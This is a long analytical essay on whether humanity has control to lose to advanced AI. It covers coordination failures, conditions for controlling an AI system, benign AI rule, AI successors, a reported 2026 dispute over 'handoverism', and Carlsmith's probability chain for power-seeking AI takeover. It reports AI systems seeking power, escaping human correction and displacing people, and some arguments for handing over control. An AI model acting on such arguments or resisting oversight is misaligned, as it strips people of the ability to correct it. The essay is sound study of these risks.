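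Joint action is humanity's ability to act together on a shared aim. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. The eradication of smallpox is a more encouraging case. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and donated huge amounts of vaccine, an American doctor led the intensified campaign from 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The two superpowers cooperated on this during the Cold War. But emissions are harder to cut because whole economies depend on fossil fuels, while nobody's livelihood depended on smallpox.

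Correction is the ability to notice a bad course and change it. It resembles what David Manheim and Aidan Homewood (2025) call oversight of an AI system, which means detecting and fixing failures, while control means preventing them. Humans have corrected their course on climate slowly and only in part. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, UN projections pointed to 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming this century, and ten years later to about 2.8 under existing policies. Humans corrected the smallpox campaign much faster. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria who was short of vaccine, vaccinated only the people around known cases, and the outbreak stopped. Other countries then adopted his method.

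### The case that nobody steers

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) argues that competition often produces results that all the competitors dislike. He names this process after Moloch, the god to whom ancient parents supposedly sacrificed their children. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he is $299 better off whatever the others do. If all the farmers reason like this, they go back to earning nothing, although they would all prefer the clean lake.

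The rise of agriculture may be a real case on a much larger scale. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, who had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

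When the economist Robin Hanson gave 79 talks about a book on a possible future, audience members asked how that future could come about if most people didn't want it. In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson answers that they were treating history as a weighted average of what everyone wants. He thinks coordination is much harder than this view implies, and that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough. In another essay, *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly*, he advises people to work out what will happen if they do nothing to steer, since humanity will probably steer very little.

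Hanson is right about most inventions, but there are exceptions. Countries with very different politics have passed similar laws against human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. Governments also agreed to restrict CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. The fish farms suggest why competition does not always prevent cooperation. A fine of $300 a month would keep every filter running, and even a completely selfish farmer has a reason to vote for it.

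Slightly less selfish farmers would still switch off their filters in the fish farm example, although *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog *Nintil*, suggests that people need only be 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent for the outlook to improve a good deal. If each farmer gives the other farmers' profits a twentieth of the weight he gives his own, the $999 they lose in total when he switches off his filter counts as about $50 to him, so he will still do it to gain $299. A little kindness probably helps more by making people willing to keep agreements and report cheats. Assadi describes fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, who divided their waters into numbered places in the 1970s, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They policed the system without help from the state.

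Nobody knows whether such arrangements can work for the whole world. Assadi lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among many states, or defences good enough to let a community ignore its competitors. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of happening if those listed before it have failed. The chance that none of them happens is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If competition always produces an evolutionary future without them, the chance of such a future is at least that high.

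Modern people may also have more freedom than their descendants will. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and expanding it could make them richer. They can do this because their people live far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. Assadi thinks both conditions may be temporary.

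Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power that would protect human values from competition, and he thinks a superintelligence could do this. If he is right, humans do not have much control to lose, but building the wrong AI could destroy their best chance of gaining it. Assadi likewise thinks that AGIs with stable goals could help humanity choose its future for the first time.

### Whose control?

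Ngo described the danger as AIs whose goals "conflict with our own". But if people recruit AIs as allies against one another, as one of his readers expected, "our own" doesn't refer to a single set of shared goals. Someone living under a dictatorship today has almost no say in humanity's future. If the dictator used AI to conquer the world, humans would still be in control, but having a human ruler would make little difference to that person.

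Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three kinds of loss that "disempowerment" can mean. Domination is being subject to someone else's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for instance because food or shelter is out of reach. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The first two happen to individuals, so they don't depend on treating humanity as a group. Disenfranchisement happens to the species, and by Bales's definition it does not occur as long as even one human tyrant is making the decisions, even if almost every other human has lost whatever influence they had.

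The objection shows that "humans stay in control" is a poor description of a good outcome, but it doesn't show that humans have no control to lose. Groups whose members disagree can still decide things by bargaining. A couple who compromise on where to live have chosen their home, even if each would have preferred a different one. Assadi counts a future as chosen if the main powers could have agreed on it, even if none of them likes it best.

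Rival countries may also find it easier to agree before they know which will win. The United States and China could promise that whichever first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that both could gain from this, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power is worth more to them than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make such a promise, and it may have no reason to keep one it made earlier. The agreement would therefore need a way to bind a winner whom nobody else could punish.

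### Humanity's potential and its human institutions

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is more confident that humans have control. In *The Precipice* (2020), he writes that humanity, unlike chimpanzees, is in control of its own fate, because people could choose among a vast range of futures if enough of them wanted to.

The condition "if enough people wanted to" matters a great deal. A hundred prisoners could overpower two guards if they all rushed at once, but nobody wants to go first, so we wouldn't say that the prisoners control the prison. Still, the prisoners would lose something important if the guards chained them to the wall, even if they had never planned to escape. Ord describes a similar loss when he defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole range of futures still open to it, which people can lose without ever having used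 it.

Ord wants humanity first to reduce the risk of catastrophe and keep it low, and then to spend a long time reflecting on what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He does not claim that humanity already knows what future it wants, so this is a good answer to anyone who thinks humanity has nothing to lose because nobody is directing its future at present. It is a weaker answer to Alexander, who could reply that a future is not really open to people if competition will always stop them from reaching it. Ord says fairly little about futures that everyone helps to bring about even though nobody wants them.

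Another reply is that even a world that nobody steers is made up of human beings. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. In Bales's view, humanity is safer from extinction because people who care about its survival make many of the important decisions. *The choice transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, adds that companies can pursue things other than profit partly because their rivals also have owners and employees with consciences.

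This pull towards human interests is often weak, and it may favour only some humans. Ships' crews, bankers and governments, for example, kept the Atlantic slave trade going for more than three centuries. But the pull helps explain why unplanned change has so far left a world in which billions of people can live. If AI systems replaced the people inside institutions, humanity would lose this protection, even if it had never controlled its future.

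### Control of an AI system

*Control Inversion* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sets out five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI. Suppose that an AI runs a country's electricity grid. The conditions would then require something like this:

- **Comprehension:** its operators can understand what it is doing and why.
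- **Changing goals:** they can tell it to aim for cleaner power instead of cheaper power, and it will.
- **Setting limits:** they can forbid it to cut off hospitals, whatever the savings.
- **Overriding decisions:** they can reverse a particular choice, such as closing a power station.
- **Shutting down:** they can turn it off in an emergency.

Aguirre argues that people could not meet these conditions with a superintelligence, even one that meant well. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of his company. While he sleeps for eight hours, his staff do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who finds the analogy quite persuasive, explains in *Import AI 435* that the staff are not disloyal, but they cannot keep waiting for answers and gradually arrange things so that they don't need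 to ask. The executive could still reverse any decision, but by the time he heard of it, the company would have made hundreds of others that depended on it.

Slow supervisors can keep some control if others watch on their behalf. Voters choose a government only every few years, and it makes thousands of decisions in between, but courts, journalists and opposition parties work at the government's speed. People might similarly use some AIs to watch others, or require a fast system to wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. Waiting takes time, however, so a company whose rivals don't wait may abandon the rule. Aguirre's case against control therefore depends partly on competition as well as on speed.

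His conditions concern control of a system, which is much narrower than control of the future. Every fish farmer can have perfect control of his own filter while the lake still fills with waste. *What Success Might Look Like*, a sketch of a good future with superintelligent AI, describes a woman who controls her company and its AI, and infers that "by extension" her society controls its destiny. This doesn't follow, because people can each control their own part without controlling the combined result. People can also lose control of a system without losing control of the future. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for several days in July 2026, but people found out and stopped them.

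The two kinds of control merge when people depend on many systems too heavily to stop them. Aguirre expects competition to make executives and generals hand over more and more decisions, and in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he predicts that people will eventually be no more able to turn off AI systems than they are now to turn off oil companies, the internet or capitalism. The comparison leaves more hope than he intends, because governments made the oil industry take the lead out of petrol even though nobody could shut the industry down. That correction took far too long, since companies began adding lead in the 1920s and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021.

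### What humans have to lose

The premise that humans now have control is true if control means supremacy or influence. But losing supremacy matters only because of what the new supreme power might do or prevent, and humans would probably keep some influence even after a takeover, as gorillas have. If control means joint action, losing it would be serious, but humans have had it so rarely that the premise would be false for most of the things that matter. According to *The choice transition*, people have some foresight, some concern for the distant future and some ability to coordinate, but not enough of any of them to choose their course.

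Defining control as the ability to correct mistakes fits the argument best. Humans have enough of this ability for the premise to be true, because they have noticed and reversed some very large mistakes, including ones that powerful people profited from. Losing it permanently would matter because any later mistake might then last, including ones nobody has yet recognised. This kind of control also doesn't require humanity to know what future it wants, or to agree on one.

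Disagreement can even help. West German pharmacies began selling thalidomide in 1957, and the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it because she was not satisfied with the evidence of its safety. A single world authority might have approved it everywhere. AI systems that people use against one another could preserve some of this independence between countries, unless competition between the systems' owners made every country take the same risks.

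On this meaning, a defender of the second-species argument has to show that AI systems would stop people from noticing mistakes or acting on them, but not that humanity is steering its future. Greater ability alone does not prevent correction because, as Bales points out, one party can become able to do more without anyone else becoming able to do less. A scientist who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. An AI that found errors in climate models or drug trials would make people better at correcting mistakes, while an AI that controlled what they knew, or that they could no longer refuse, would make them worse at it.

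The gorilla comparison is weaker here than it first appears. Gorillas may have lost supremacy over their forests, but they were never able to see that the forests were shrinking and agree to act. Humans have that ability, so they could lose something gorillas never had. They can also use it now to change how they build AI.

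## Would losing control be a catastrophe if the AI were benign?

An AI could take away people's ability to correct mistakes and still look after them well. It might eradicate malaria, prevent wars and make everyone rich more reliably than any human government. AI Impacts ends its argument about handing over decisions with the premise that a future without human control would probably be bad for humans. If the AI is benign, that premise is false, so anyone who still calls the loss of control a catastrophe needs a different reason.

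The answer depends on which of three arrangements people have in mind. Under revocable rule, people agree to let an AI govern and can dismiss it later. Under kind rule, the AI governs well but nobody can remove it. Under replacement, humans disappear and AIs take their place.

Agreeing to an arrangement doesn't make it revocable. In 1660 the Danish estates, some of them under pressure, made the crown hereditary and let King Frederick III settle the constitution. He established an absolute monarchy, which lasted until 1848, long after everyone who had agreed to it was dead. Similarly, if people voted to give an AI permanent power, they would from then on be ruled kindly at best, with no right to reverse the decision.

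### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom requires more than being left alone. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he is unfree because the master could stop him at any moment without answering to anyone. Pettit calls this domination, which means having the power to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, even if one never uses it. He later used the example of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and forbids her very little, but she still needs his permission for everything she does.

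Interference is different when the people subject to it control it. Odysseus's sailors, for example, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, but on his orders. Pettit's theory therefore explains why rule that people can revoke might be acceptable when rule that is merely kind is not.

However, the theory is also an objection to AIs that don't govern. A superintelligence that obeyed every order but could overpower people whenever it chose would have the same power over them as a kind master. One could reply that it lacks this power if its training has made disobedience practically impossible, but by the same reasoning an AI ruler wouldn't dominate anyone if its training had made cruelty practically impossible. Non-domination is therefore a better argument against building an AI that could overpower people than against letting it rule.

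Human government has a similar problem. The philosopher Thomas Simpson pointed out in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower the rest, so if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, nobody has ever been free. Pettit's defenders can reply that the likelihood of interference matters too, but then a reliably kind AI might dominate people less than their neighbours do.

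Even if rule by a benign AI is domination, it may not be a catastrophe. Most people in history have lived under masters, husbands or kings they could not remove. This wronged them, but it left most of what was good in their lives intact.

### Lost skills and lost purpose

In *Human Compatible*, Russell worries about enfeeblement, in which people stop learning how to run their civilisation because machines do it for them. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing on their knowledge through teaching and learning. Until now they had no choice, because knowledge that no living person understood was useless. If machines can use that knowledge instead, each person may see little point in years of hard study, and humanity as a whole will lose its independence.

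Some evidence suggests that skills fade this way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so some other change between the periods may explain the drop.

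People can also get results without ever having had the skill. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a friend who had never run Pokémon Blue. He asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the game and had a world record after a couple of days of prompting.

People don't need to be the best at something to find purpose in it. Chess has thrived since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and players use programs to improve. Losing a skill isn't always bad either, since hardly anyone misses being able to make flint tools. A benign AI might even protect people from enfeeblement by leaving some tasks to them, as parents eventually stop tying their children's shoelaces. Russell thinks well-designed machines would try to do this but that short-sighted people might overrule them. If so, enfeeblement is a greater danger when people keep control than when a wise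 AI has it.

Enfeeblement matters most because it can leave people unable to end an AI's rule that they could once have revoked. Voters who no longer understand what an AI does can't judge whether to dismiss it, and they couldn't run things themselves if they dismissed it. Sam Altman described a similar danger at the Federal Reserve in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). He imagined people relying on systems they can't understand until society veers off in a strange direction without "a drop of malevolence from anyone". Kulveit and colleagues likewise fear that AI will weaken voting and consumer choice, which could happen without any change in the law.

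### No remedy

A benign AI might not stay benign, or people might have been wrong to think it was benign. Once they had lost control, they would have no way to correct either problem.

Denmark's absolute monarchy had this problem. Christian VII, who became king in 1766, was seriously mentally ill, and the law provided no way to replace him. His doctor, Johann Struensee, came to govern in his name, but rivals at court had Struensee arrested in 1772. They could do this because royal power depended on soldiers and officials who were willing to change sides. People might have no such opportunity against a superintelligence.

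Small risks also add up when nobody can correct a fault. Suppose an AI ruler has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of going permanently wrong. Its chance of staying good for a thousand years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If people could catch and repair nine faults in ten, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. An AI might reduce it by storing copies of its original values and checking itself against them. Human government is also risky, since a few leaders could start a nuclear war at any time. If people ran a 0.2 per cent risk of irreversible disaster each year, they would do worse than an AI ruler that took no steps to reduce its own risk. The argument therefore depends on comparing the two risks, and nobody has good figures for either.

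Storing the original values would help only if those values were right. An AI that preserved the moral opinions of educated Europeans in 1700 would have preserved slavery. Our moral opinions presumably contain mistakes too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "outright dystopian" to lock civilisation into the values of the present century in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that reflected and changed its mind could avoid this lock-in, but people would have trouble telling whether the changes were moral progress or moral drift, especially if the AI understood ethics much better than they did.

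This is the most convincing argument against rule by a benign AI. It requires only the possibility of error, not a special theory of freedom. It would no longer be convincing if people could be certain that the AI was good and would remain so.

### Self-government for its own sake

Manuel Quezon, who led the campaign for Philippine independence, reportedly preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Many people feel the same about being governed by an AI, and some would even if they were sure it would never make a mistake. An adult whose mother chose her job, home and husband would be missing something, even if her mother chose better than she would have.

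Quezon reportedly added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own, which is the argument about remedies again. To find out whether self-government is valuable in itself, we have to imagine an AI that needs no correcting and ask whether anything is still missing.

The comparison with the adult daughter doesn't settle this, because an AI could govern the world and still let people choose their own jobs and spouses. They would lose their share in collective decisions, which for most people is tiny. A voter in a large country will probably never decide an election, but she may still care that the country governs itself, as a singer in a large choir may care that the choir really sings instead of miming to a recording.

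How much self-government is worth depends on what people would have to give up to keep it. If they had to choose between governing themselves and ending malaria, many parents in malarial countries would choose to end malaria. But a benign AI could give people the cure without ruling them. The choice becomes hard only when people would reject the AI's advice and others would suffer as a result, for example if one country insisted on starting a war.

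### If welfare is what matters

Some philosophers hold that only welfare, or how well lives go for those who live them, ultimately matters. On this view, self-government is valuable because it usually makes lives better. If handing control to an AI made lives better still, it would be a gain. Welfarists can give some weight to people's dislike of being ruled, since it makes their lives worse, but later generations might not share that dislike.

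Scott Alexander at first hoped for a superintelligent "Gardener" to protect human values from competition. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as later preferring to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people have satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. In his view, they could then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

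The welfare argument is valid, but it requires the ruler to care about people's welfare as a whole, which is more than being fond of them. Elon Musk has compared the future of humanity under superintelligence to that of pet Labradors. People love their dogs, but they have bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Owners like the look, and the pugs couldn't object. An AI that was fond of people might breed, train or entertain them into whatever it found most appealing.

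### AI successors

If welfare is what matters, non-human welfare may count too. Machines that could enjoy their lives might be worth as much as people, and there might be far more of them. Hans Moravec welcomed robot heirs for somewhat different reasons, and several people in the AI industry now defend similar views.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped invent reinforcement learning, is the most distinguished of them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect succession: humanity has no unified view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. This is close to the second-species argument, but Sutton thinks people should be proud of the result. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him discussing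 an outcome in which AIs kill everyone: "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life"?

Sutton is right that humans needn't be the last intelligent species, but that doesn't make it acceptable to kill them. Most people accept that their grandchildren will take their place, but they would still object if their grandchildren murdered them to take it. Sutton also gives little reason to think that whatever wins the competition will be better than what it replaces, rather than just stronger.

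Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, sets a higher standard. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities. He doesn't assume the first superintelligence would qualify, and he has called for international coordination to avoid racing to build an unworthy one.

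Paul Christiano had examined the question more cautiously in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). He wrote that a future run by AIs could be good either because the AIs wanted what humans want or because they flourished on their own terms and people could be happy for them. He called an AI a "good successor" if giving it control of the universe would be reasonable. This test is harder to pass than having feelings that matter, since a cruel person's feelings matter but we wouldn't want him to run the universe. Christiano also explored a version of the golden rule, in which people would hand over control only to an AI that would have done the same in their place.

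Christiano guessed that flourishing AIs might recover 25 per cent of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI. He thought further reflection could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90 per cent. This range matters more than the guess because it suggests that people who handed control to AIs now would have little idea how good the outcome would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on computer chips and have nothing like human values, and they think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they argue that a superintelligence built in a hurry would not fulfil even these broad values. It might not be conscious, and if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of other flourishing minds. It might take the resources that alien civilisations or other kinds of AI would have needed.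 Someone who wants a varied future should therefore not give absolute power to a superintelligence that does not share that goal.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are endlessly complex and no two are alike, but nobody is watching, because the AI has dismantled itself to make more of them. A person who thinks any future with enough complexity or intelligence is good would have to call this future good.

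The story shows that intelligence and complexity are not enough, but it doesn't show that real AIs would behave like this. Even if most *possible* minds don't care about others, we can infer little from that about the ones people will actually train, as Ben Garfinkel argued about possible goals in general. An AI that has learned from human writing may have picked up some human sympathy. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need their prediction to be certain, because they propose waiting, and anyone who wants a worthy successor can build one later. Faggella should find that easy to accept. Sutton's argument for going ahead depends on succession being inevitable, but that wouldn't make it welcome.

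### Which outcomes are existential catastrophes

Since an existential catastrophe can be either extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value, each arrangement gets a different verdict.

| Arrangement | Have people lost control? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable rule | No, if they really could dismiss the AI | No |
| Kind rule | Yes | Only if it is permanent and most of the future's possible value is lost |
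| Replacement | Yes | Yes, because humans are extinct |

The claim that losing control would be a catastrophe is hardest to defend if the AI is kind. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points, and *s* of these come from people governing themselves. If a kind AI takes control and achieves 90 per cent of everything else, the future is worth 0.9 × (100 − *s*). This is less than 50 only if *s* is more than about 44, and few people believe that self-government accounts for nearly half the value of the best possible future.

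But the AI might achieve much less than 90 per cent of everything else. It could keep eight billion people comfortable on Earth for ever but never allow the discoveries, new ways of life or settlements in space that might have followed. A future that achieved only 40 per cent of everything else would be an existential catastrophe even if self-government were worth nothing and nobody living in that future ever suffered or noticed the loss.

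Whether replacing humans with AIs would be an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. Bostrom's definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include AIs that people had built, and to the destruction of its potential. Toby Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Replacement by Soares's puppet shows would be an existential catastrophe under either definition. Replacement by flourishing successors might not be, though killing eight billion people would still be an atrocity.

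To conclude that losing control would be an existential catastrophe, a defender of the second-species argument also has to argue that the AI would probably not be benign, or that its mistakes would be permanent and very harmful.

### The dispute of November 2026

"Handoverism" is the idea that people should hand control of the future to AI. The heads of the leading AI companies argued about it in public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The welfare argument she described is that once an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare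 this with giving up driving when self-driving cars are safer.

Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how common the view is. She also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a court case, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several remarks by Dario Amodei. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

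Other executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a *New York Times* event he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. In an October lecture at Harvard, he said people in the industry share this consensus because they think the replacement is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

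Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, writing software or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, since they were building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

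Amodei's distinction is sensible, since a passenger who tells a car where to go keeps control of the journey. But some tasks are part of governing. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Anyone who decides who gets what is governing, even if someone else set the task. Whether people would still be in charge depends on whether they could overrule the AI or take the task back.

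Commentators disagree about whether the denial was sincere. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements support the accusation. Williams also cites Teslo's impression, not based on a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

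On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personality and called for human oversight of decisions about life and freedom (InfoVaticana, *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

The executives all rejected rule by kind AIs, at least in public, but none explained how people would keep the power to dismiss AIs that did most of the world's work. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know how unpopular a handover would be and have no better plan. Every alternative he has seen, apart from not building superintelligent AI, seems to him worse or too unstable to last.

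## Default presumptions and probability chains

A default presumption is a claim that we should expect an outcome unless someone gives specific reasons against it. For example, all plans for keeping control of AI look unstable to Mowshowitz, and anyone who shares that view will naturally expect people to lose control and ask for reasons to think otherwise. In the short versions of the second-species argument, the gorillas' fate is the default, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why humans will escape it.

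Other writers use a probability chain. They split the disaster into successive steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The results vary widely. Joe Carlsmith used a chain to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's report was clear and well reasoned, but he put the risk at 77 per cent or more and attributed part of the difference to the method.

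### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's chain, in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, concerns AI systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith estimated how likely it was that, by 2070:

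1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
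5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps coming true. Their product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

The two lowest estimates, for steps 3 and 5, reduce the final probability most. Carlsmith gave step 3 40 per cent partly because developers might remove most power-seeking by selecting strongly against it in training, and because companies have reasons not to release systems they distrust. On step 5, a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from ending human control, and it might frighten governments into acting.

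Carlsmith described the figures as unstable. The overall estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on Carlsmith's mood, and putting low and high values into every step gave a range of 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent but left the original six numbers in the report, so readers can't tell which steps changed.

The first two steps have arguably already come true, since companies are spending enormous sums on agents that prove famous theorems and break into computers. The other four probabilities were conditional on those two steps, so multiplying them gives an updated estimate of about 10 per cent. This estimate isn't adjusted for anything else people have learned since 2021, such as how recent models behave.

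### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks probability chains tend to make events look much less likely than they are, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the following year. One miss doesn't discredit the method, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, but there are reasons to distrust how Silver got his number.

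Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes Yudkowsky's list of what goes wrong when people estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened when they judge the later ones, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

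The first mistake can be large. Suppose a disaster takes six steps, each with a 60 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 4.7 per cent. But suppose every step depends on how hard it is to control an AI's goals. If it is hard, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, 30 per cent. Nobody knows which is true, and the two are equally likely. Each step on its own still has a 60 per cent chance, but the chance of all six is now 27 per cent. Each step that happens is evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance of the next step rises from 60 per cent to 75, then 84, and eventually about 90. Someone who uses 60 per cent for all six steps will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five.

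Knowing the rule may not be enough, because it is hard to react to an imagined surprise as strongly as to a real one. According to Arbital, prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of winning the nomination. That implied roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Anyone who proposed those numbers without a market to cite might have sounded overconfident.

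Kaufman concedes this difficulty but defends the method. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and saw no other route to success worth counting. Kaufman had also decided in advance what result would be good enough to sign up, and so was not looking for an excuse to be sceptical. An earlier version of the estimate did go wrong, because it had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

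Kaufman points out that businesses use the same method to predict how many people will become customers, and that it works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many visitors to its website click through to the next page, and nobody can collect similar data on civilisations going from step 3 of Carlsmith's chain to step 4.

### Soares's chain for survival

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies Yudkowsky's criticism to Carlsmith's report. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between these figures, so Soares suspects that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

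Soares estimated 77 per cent (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95) using a three-step version of the chain from Carlsmith's appendix, and 69 per cent using quick guesses for all six steps. Soares took the gap as a sign of having made the same mistake. But the gap is only eight points, while Soares and Carlsmith differ by 72, so most of their disagreement must be about AI. Carlsmith's three-step estimate also comes to about 5 per cent, but this is not an independent check because Carlsmith had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

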